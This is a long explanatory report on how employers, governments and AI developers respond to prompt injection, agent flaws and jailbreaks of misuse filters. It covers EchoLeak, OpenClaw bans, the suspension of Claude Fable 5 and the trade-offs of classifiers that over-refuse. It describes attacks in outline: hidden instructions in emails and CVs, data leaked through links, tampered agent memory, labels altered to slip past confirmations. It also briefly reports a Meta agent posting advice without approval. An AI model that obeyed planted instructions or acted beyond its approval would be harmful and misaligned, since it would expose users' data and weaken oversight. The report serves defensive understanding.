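All of these were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often criminals succeed. But they weaken the developers' claim that continuous repair keeps the risk under control. Unlike prompt injection, a missing check on who is sending a command is an ordinary programming fault that a developer can remove completely. Anthropic fixed a more worrying fault of this kind, described by VPN Central, that attackers could exploit without a click from the user. But its repair after LayerX's report was partial, as Perplexity's first repair of Comet had been, and Anthropic kept the product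 on sale in the meantime.

The LayerX demonstration also casts doubt on confirmations, which both Anthropic and OpenAI had relied on from the start. The researchers avoided some of the requests for confirmation. They also altered what Claude saw on the screen, removing the labels that marked information as sensitive so that sharing it looked harmless. Requiring approval for every action gives a user some protection against a model that misunderstands a page, but much less against an attacker who controls both the page and the request.

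## Employers and agencies deciding whether to allow AI assistants

An employer that buys an AI assistant can't repair the model, but it can decide who may use it, what it may read and what actions the assistant may take without approval. Since December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has advised organisations to make these decisions on the assumption that prompt injection will never go away.

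### The NCSC's advice

The advice came from David C, one of the centre's technical directors, in a blog post of 8 December 2025 titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that many security specialists misjudge prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older attack that they know how to stop.

In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and any outside material as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden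 a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks nobody can fix it in them. He regards existing defences, such as training models to favour their real instructions, as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He predicted only that some risk would remain, so the much lower attack rates that developers published in 2026 don't refute him.

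He therefore tells the people responsible for a system to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and recommends four kinds of measure:

- **Awareness.** Developers and managers should know that the attack exists, since even experienced web developers often don't understand it.
- **Design.** Fixed rules outside the model should limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read.
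- **Making attacks harder.** Marking outside text as data helps somewhat. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. Buyers should beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.
- **Monitoring.** The owner should log what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed actions may be an early warning.

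The design measure is the most useful to an employer. David C says that an attack is, at worst, the same as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. An employer can apply this without any technical knowledge by listing the tools and asking what a hostile stranger would do with them. But this exercise leaves out how likely an attack is, so it will lead to more cautious decisions than a cost formula would.

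If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He leaves the owner to decide how much risk is tolerable. A recruiter could probably tolerate a CV scorer that, when fooled, wastes an hour on a bad interview, but not one that can also open other applicants' files or send job offers.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported that most authorities see giving up language models as the only way to avoid prompt injection, and that this is no longer really possible. Even if that is true of the economy as a whole, an employer can still refuse a particular assistant or a particular use of it.

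### Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let an outsider make Copilot send out private information without the victim clicking on anything. Windows Central reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and said there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. In an advisory published on 11 June, Microsoft rated the flaw critical but told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek.

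The Copilot flaw was far easier for IT departments to handle than Log4Shell, because they had no vulnerable copies to find and no patch to install. But customers used the vulnerable assistant for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, without being told about it. Microsoft had the usual justification for secrecy, since a repair was on its way, but a law firm that would have switched Copilot off in the meantime didn't know it had a reason to.

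The repair also covered only this attack. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He blamed a combination that he calls the "lethal trifecta": a system can read private data, it reads text from strangers, and it has some way to send data out. Microsoft could block one way out, but Copilot needs the first two abilities to be useful. Its customers still had to decide:

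- which files it should be able to search, since a salary list that the whole company can open by mistake does little harm until an assistant finds it
- whether it should read emails from outsiders at all
- whether they trusted Microsoft to hear of the next flaw before criminals did.

The last of these is mostly a judgment about the supplier. A customer could reasonably credit Microsoft for requiring no work from customers in June and fault it for the four months.

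### Why a patch may not restore an agent

EchoLeak could leak data, but nobody reported that it left anything behind in Copilot. Agents that keep a memory between sessions are harder to clean after an attack. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Ruflo (formerly Claude Flow), open-source software for running groups of AI agents. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. Attackers without an account could take over an installation, read stored conversations, steal the keys to the owner's accounts with AI providers, and change what the agents remembered.

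Within 24 hours, Ruflo released a fix that also made a locked-down configuration the default. But the fix changed only the program, not the agents' memory. If an attacker had already added a note to an accounting agent's memory saying that invoices from a certain supplier need no checking, the patched agent would still follow it.

The advice to owners was to replace their keys, check the agents' memory for tampering and rebuild the installation from a clean copy. Checking the memory is the difficult part because an investigator can compare a program with the publisher's original, but there is no original of a memory that an agent built up by itself. A false note about invoices looks much like a true one. An owner who has dated backups and knows when the attack happened can restore one from before it, but will lose whatever the agent has learned since that backup.

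SC Media names no victims, so the flaw was dangerous but isn't known to have harmed anyone. Still, an employer that switches off an agent because of a flaw shouldn't switch it back on merely because a patch is available. It also has a reason to turn off permanent memory for any agent that reads material from strangers, even though people will then have to tell the agent the same things repeatedly.

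### An email assistant that may read but not send

Patches don't remove the general weakness, so an employer controls the risk mainly by limiting the assistant's access. For example, a sales manager's assistant might read the whole mailbox, look up earlier correspondence, and write and send replies, which gives it all three parts of Willison's trifecta. If the employer removes its ability to send, the assistant only drafts replies and the manager sends them.

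Suppose an email arrives with a hidden instruction to pass on the customer list, and the model obeys. It can't forward the list, but it could still do harm in other ways:

1. It could include the list in a draft reply to the attacker. The manager has to notice this before sending.
2. It could put private data into a web link in its summary of the email, so that the data leaves when the link is opened. EchoLeak used a link in this way. The employer therefore also has to block outside links and images in the assistant's answers, and any other tool that reaches the internet.
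3. It could give the manager false information, such as a new bank account for a supplier. Removing access does nothing about this. The company needs a separate rule, for example that staff telephone the supplier before changing any bank details.

"Read but not send" thus requires several settings and at least one office rule. It is also looser than a principle that David C recommends, which came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that principle, a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't search the manager's mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. It could summarise the email, but it couldn't look up the sender's last order to answer it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the principle's author conceded it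 would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

To illustrate how an employer might choose, suppose that each year 2% of mailboxes receive an email that takes control of the assistant.

| What the assistant may do | Time saved per year | Harm if an attack succeeds | Expected harm per year | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything and send | $2,000 | $150,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
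| Read everything and write drafts | $1,400 | $10,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Read each outside email in isolation | $600 | $2,000 | $40 | $560 |

The model is equally easy to fool in all three rows, but the attacker's gain falls much faster from row to row than the time saved. With these figures, drafting is the best choice if attackers take control of between about one mailbox in 230 and one in ten. Few employers know their rate of attacks, but this range is wide enough that many could say with some confidence that their rate falls within it.

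The result depends on the manager reading the drafts. If a busy manager sends them all unread, an attack may do nearly as much harm as before. The employer would then lose about $1,600 per mailbox, which is worse than letting the assistant send its own emails.

### The restrictions on OpenClaw

Microsoft sells Copilot to employers, who can set limits before anyone uses it. But OpenClaw reached many workplaces because employees installed it. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published this open-source agent in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read email, manage files and run commands. It became popular within weeks, while it was still called Clawdbot and then Moltbot.

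In early February 2026, three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told their staff not to use the AI agent OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets" (Seo, 2026, *AI Freely Controls Computers*). Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* cited earlier reports of flaws that exposed users' account keys and of prompt injection attacks that extracted personal and financial information. Microsoft's AI safety team had also called the agent too vulnerable for business use.

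Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies followed in March. One person told Reuters that regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to use OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. Another said their agency had only advised against it. *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, adds that some notices only required prior approval. Several organisations told employees who had already installed the agent to report it so it could be checked and perhaps removed. One person said a ban extended to the families of military personnel.

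Other Chinese authorities were promoting the same software. Several local governments offered subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw, and the Futian district of Shenzhen had used it to make an agent for civil servants. In the week of the restrictions, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines for using OpenClaw securely, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Stricter rules for state banks than for start-ups make some sense, because a bank holds other people's data, while a start-up that loses its own files mainly harms itself.

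Hong Kong's government told all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to its network. In RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026), the technology minister, Sun Dong, named the risks as excessive permissions, data leakage and system intrusion. The Standard reported that departments must assess the risks of any software before they install it, so the instruction mostly enforced an existing rule.

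These owners objected to what OpenClaw could access and how little anyone controlled it, though none cited an attack on its own systems. Banning it caused them little disruption because no important work depended on it yet. They also couldn't rely on a central repair like the one for EchoLeak, since whoever had installed a copy had to update it. Even the project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, said there was "no perfectly secure set-up", in an interview covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*.

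Some organisations wrote more detailed rules. CloudOne Digital banned the agent from company devices and from company data on any device, so staff may not connect it to their work email from home. In its *Company-Wide Security Alert*, the company tells anyone who has already used the agent, "even briefly", to disconnect it and inform the security team, which will replace keys and check the device. A ban alone would not remove any exposure from earlier use.

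The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) forbids staff to use OpenClaw with any university data but allows them to study it. In its *Cybersecurity Alert*, HKUST asks them to run it in a disposable, isolated environment with new accounts and no sensitive information. The university can still get most of what it wants from OpenClaw, since its researchers mainly want to learn how such agents behave. The same restrictions would make OpenClaw useless to an office that wanted help with its real email.

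### AI browsers, built-in features and bans that ended

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner wrote that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", including Comet and ChatGPT Atlas (quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, its analysts were concerned about prompt injection, and also feared that agents would make expensive mistakes when buying things or give passwords to fake websites. They also thought employees might have the browser complete their cybersecurity training.

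Only some of these fears concern attackers, since a browser that resisted every prompt injection could still order the wrong laptops. Gartner wanted the block to last until companies could manage the risks adequately, which is reasonable but includes no measurable test that an IT department could use to decide when to lift it. Blocking these agents by name has also become harder, because employers now have to control desktop apps and Chrome extensions as well as browsers.

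In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the AI features built into its members' and staff's work devices, such as tools that summarise text, because its IT department could not guarantee the security of data that those features sent to outside companies. In October 2026 a US order barred civilian agencies from buying or using products of the Chinese company DeepSeek. *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government feared sensitive data could reach Beijing. Neither concern depends on anyone having discovered a flaw.

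Organisations rarely announce that they have lifted a ban on an AI assistant, but the US House of Representatives did. In March 2024 it barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, three months after Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that members and staff would get Copilot with stronger legal and data protections. The House had objected to where its data went, which a supplier can change with a different contract and different servers. Microsoft would have had no comparable way to satisfy an objection to prompt injection.

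The same distinction helps in judging products meant to make OpenClaw acceptable to employers. In March 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which runs the agent in a closed environment and applies the employer's rules on which files and network connections it may use, according to UT Austin. These are fixed limits outside the model, so they fit the NCSC's advice. Kakao's platform for outside developers also supports OpenClaw, using access codes that expire after ten minutes, Digital Today reported, but this did not lift Kakao's restriction on its own staff.

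Employers have been slow to lift bans on AI agents. On 29 September 2026, the OpenClaw project announced that it was developing a version for businesses with central controls. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most organisations' IT departments still banned such agents by default. Lin was promoting a product, so he or she probably had little reason to exaggerate the extent of the bans.

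### Whether bans push staff towards unapproved tools

The most common objection to a ban is that employees will ignore it. Glaser argues in *Why companies shouldn’t ban OpenClaw* that curious people will keep experimenting but stop telling colleagues what they learn, so the company loses the expertise it will need to use agents safely later. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called Gartner's advice a futile attempt to police a technology already used throughout most companies. Imperial College London's *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* points out that no university banned the free operating system Linux.

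The comparison with Linux is weak, because Linux doesn't follow instructions it finds in an email. The claim about employees is more plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The investor Brianne Kimmel told VentureBeat that people were trying these agents "on evenings and weekends" and that companies could hardly prevent it. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that OpenClaw use kept growing despite the warnings. But a developer who tries an agent on a private computer at home hasn't broken CloudOne's rules or put its data at risk. The objection needs evidence that a ban led employees to give the agent access to company data, or to hide its use when they would otherwise have reported it.

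In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv said that many organisations have no reliable inventory of where agents are running, what data they can reach or what they can do. Optiv sells help with such problems, but several other consultants in the article said much the same. An employer without an inventory can't enforce either a ban or a policy of careful permission, so the lack of one is not really an argument for allowing the agents.

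Employers that approve an agent still have to supervise it. In March 2026 an agent that Meta had built for its own staff posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee acted on the advice and, although no attacker was involved, this gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

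The objection is a better argument about how to ban agents than about whether to ban them. Employees have less reason to hide an agent if they can try it somewhere harmless, as at HKUST, or if they can report past use and get help, as at CloudOne. An employer could also offer an approved assistant with restricted access. Someone who wants help with email may well accept an assistant that only writes drafts, but is less likely to accept a complete ban.

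### What EU law requires of an owner that learns of a weakness

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system (or have one developed) and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. The Act's duties to correct or suspend a system apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Drafting ordinary business emails is not normally one of them.

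Under the Act, high-risk systems must be able to resist manipulation by outsiders, including through crafted inputs and poisoned training data, to a degree appropriate to the risks. A provider with reason to believe its system falls short of the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. Because "appropriate" is open to interpretation, fooling a system does not by itself prove a breach.

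If a deployer has reason to believe that using a system according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. In the NCSC's recruitment example, one applicant who cheats would hardly meet that condition. If outsiders could make the system reject everyone of a certain nationality, the employer would have to stop using it, even if no one had yet done so. The cost formula would not apply to that decision, however much the fallback cost.

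An employer can also unintentionally become a provider under the Act by using a general assistant that was not sold for high-risk purposes to rank job applicants. It then has a duty to correct a model it can't retrain, and in practice may only be able to disable the system.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, an employer that discovers a dangerous weakness in its recruitment system does not yet have to suspend it under these provisions, although laws against discrimination already apply.

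The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must:

- warn the authorities within 24 hours
- send them a fuller notification within 72 hours
- submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

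It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and a final report is due a month after the second. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Customers should therefore hear sooner about attacks in progress, but not necessarily about weaknesses. EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty, because nobody was known to have exploited it. The Act also doesn't cover many purely online services, or open-source software that its developers don't supply commercially.

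An employer that only uses an assistant has no reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. But if the assistant leaks personal data the employer is responsible for, EU data protection law says the employer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless harm to the people concerned is unlikely. To judge whether harm is likely, the employer needs to know what data the assistant read and where it sent that data, so the logs the NCSC recommends are useful even to an employer that has never detected an attack.

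## AI developers whose misuse filters fall short

An AI model can be dangerous because it works as intended. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could help criminals break into computers. Anthropic offered it to the public anyway because it expected misuse filters to block requests for that kind of help. If someone finds a way past the filters, Anthropic has a reason to reconsider the release.

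In April 2026 Anthropic had given a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. It said then that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public version came less than three months later. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters removed.

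### How the filters work

Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine a conversation and stop the main model from answering if a request or an answer looks dangerous. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. The second is a classifier that makes the final decision on whatever the first flags. It needs more computing power, but runs on only a small part of the traffic.

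A developer has to decide how cautious its misuse filter should be. Many requests are ambiguous, because a company's security staff look for vulnerabilities in its software just as attackers do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter may then reach only material in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

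Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The filters are the most visible safeguard, but Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of dangerous answers. Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company thinks nobody can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive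 enough that it can detect an attacker before the misuse spreads.

### What the filters cost

The first detailed figures came from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a version of Claude with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. A later design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), screened traffic in two stages. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed about a fortieth as much computing as a simpler design that applied the full classifier to everything.

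Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous. A filter that stops 95.6% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 0.38% of harmless ones would turn away about 400 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If it wrongly refused only 0.05%, it would turn away about 50.

Fable 5's filters were much more intrusive. They were triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average, though this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, even with "overly broad safeguards". Biologists were affected most, as the company sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate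 attacks.

Some customers objected to Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic told Fortune that it downgraded or rejected some requests partly for national security reasons, and that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of programming work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters' interventions. Anthropic announced at the time that its filters would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity. These percentages do not show whether the filters became more accurate or more lenient.

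### Stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025

Anthropic has had a written policy for such decisions, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The version that applied in 2025 set certain dangerous abilities as thresholds. It required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

This second condition mattered for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but had not shown that it would. Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without settling the question. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started preparing these safeguards because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to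 reach the threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them.

The safeguards included classifiers that act during a conversation and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic exempted some users from the first kind. It also protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy without any filters.

An IT department usually waits for some evidence of danger before treating a flaw as urgent. Anthropic's rule instead required evidence of safety, which is sensible when a false alarm wastes some computing and annoys some chemists, while a missed danger could kill a great many people. The rule also helped Anthropic commercially, because the company could release a model before it had finished measuring how dangerous the model was. If the filters had then proved weak, Anthropic would have lacked both adequate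 protection and proof that the model was safe without it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 became available, its filters led to a dispute with the US government. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, effective immediately. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

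Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed very little. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, Fable 5 gave criminals nothing they could not get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but because it named the models, others could easily check the claim. Some cybersecurity experts were also urging the government to lift the ban by 15 June, according to a headline listed with Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

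Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

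Like Cylance's repair in 2019, Anthropic's addressed a published technique without establishing how many others existed. Anthropic was quicker to admit this than Cylance was. It expects people to find more jailbreaks, mostly minor ones, and says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time the model returned.

The company thought the dispute had arisen partly because nobody had agreed on how to judge a jailbreak's severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

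- **Capability gain.** How much more can the user do than with other widely available tools?
- **Breadth.** For how many kinds of attack does the same jailbreak work?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much skill and how many attempts does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can someone learn the technique?

The last two questions resemble those that IT departments already ask about ordinary flaws. The first is less familiar, and the Amazon finding would have scored low on it. It is the right question for a release decision, because withholding a model prevents only the harm that people would need that model to cause. But the answer depends on which other models are available that month, and the companies drafting the scale sell many of them.

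For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal does not specify when a developer should withdraw the model.

### The pause on new releases in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened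 its monitoring.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would separately delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Several news reports treated the two measures as one. The training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values. The release pause was meant to address misuse of finished models, and it was to last for as long as the filters took to improve. Amodei's statement about the pause did not specify an attack success rate at which releases would resume, so outsiders will have to take the company's word that the filters are good enough.

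Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay did not affect the availability of current models. Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users, with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields could apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

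Delaying an unreleased model, which nobody yet depended on, was a much easier decision than suspending Fable 5 in June, which interrupted work people were already doing with it. Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safeguards, security and related problems, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Those transfers may cost the company more than the late launches.

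Amodei gives his general reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the danger from AI depends on what developers do, including what safeguards they put in place and how they test them. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. But he wants developers to slow down enough to get safely through what he considers the most dangerous period.

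### OpenAI's "Critical" models

OpenAI has made GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra available to the public although it rates both "Critical" for cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that both models took over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models ran without their safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. The test is therefore evidence of what a criminal might do after getting past OpenAI's filters, but it did not measure how hard getting past them would be.

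Like Anthropic, OpenAI treats vetted users differently from the general public. By June 2026, before the Astra models, it was giving only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' cyber abilities, according to Axios. At both companies, if a filter fails, an unvetted user can get much of the access that was meant to require vetting.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release a model rated "High" only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model needed such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified them. It has since released two models with that rating, so either it considers its safeguards sufficient or it has changed the rule.

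The 2025 version implies that a serious failure of the filters would remove the condition on which OpenAI had released the model. The company would then have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access until the risk was again low enough. This rule is clearer than the ones IT departments have for flaws without a patch, but it depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", which OpenAI interprets for itself. Unlike the federal official who accepts the risk of a government system, OpenAI built the system it is judging and profits from selling it.

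The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

### Whether one developer should hold back alone

Anthropic had gone further in the same direction in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it had pledged not to start training any model until it had sufficient safeguards. The Next Web reports that the company dropped this pledge and committed only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

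Anthropic argued in its defence that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the company wrote in its new policy, in a passage quoted by Futurism. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company did not think unilateral commitments made sense with AI advancing so rapidly.

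Critics saw the change as a retreat. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the February decision. They had collected more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in his essay but did not discuss the pledge. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also described a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because employees and customers demand them from other companies. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies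 almost always become more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that this happens but thought it was a poor trade-off. He argued that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster, and that the safety standards it sets are "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He also admits that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for staying in front.

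In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called that essay a step in the right direction. But the group wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The group's forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

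That estimate is a serious objection to using the training delay to buy time. It matters less for the release pause, which can prevent some misuse even if it does not slow research. How much it prevents depends on the other models on the market. Suppose an attacker has a 4.4% chance of getting past the filters of each of two equally useful models, and the two attempts are independent. If both models are available, the attacker has about an 8.6% chance of getting past at least one. If one developer withholds its model, the chance falls to 4.4%. But if the other developer's filters fail half the time, a pause by the careful developer lowers the attacker's chance only from about 52% to 50%.

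A pause does the most good when the withheld model is much more capable than the others available. Anthropic's latest models were roughly level with OpenAI's in late 2026, so its pause probably prevented less misuse than its decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public. A pause can also keep a developer from having the weakest filters, which is worthwhile even if it reduces the total danger only slightly.

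The release pause seems inconsistent with the February argument. Anthropic paused alone while OpenAI kept selling its models, even though Anthropic's policy no longer contained the old pledge. The two positions are compatible if delaying a product costs much less than stopping research, as it seems to. But critics of the February change can fairly reply that a pause the company can end at any time protects the public less than a commitment would.

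Amodei proposes legislation that would apply to every developer. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards. A legal requirement would remove the competitive objection within one country, but not between countries. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, "employee-like access" to its models, which may let outsiders judge whether the filters have improved.

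### Defenders who need the same abilities

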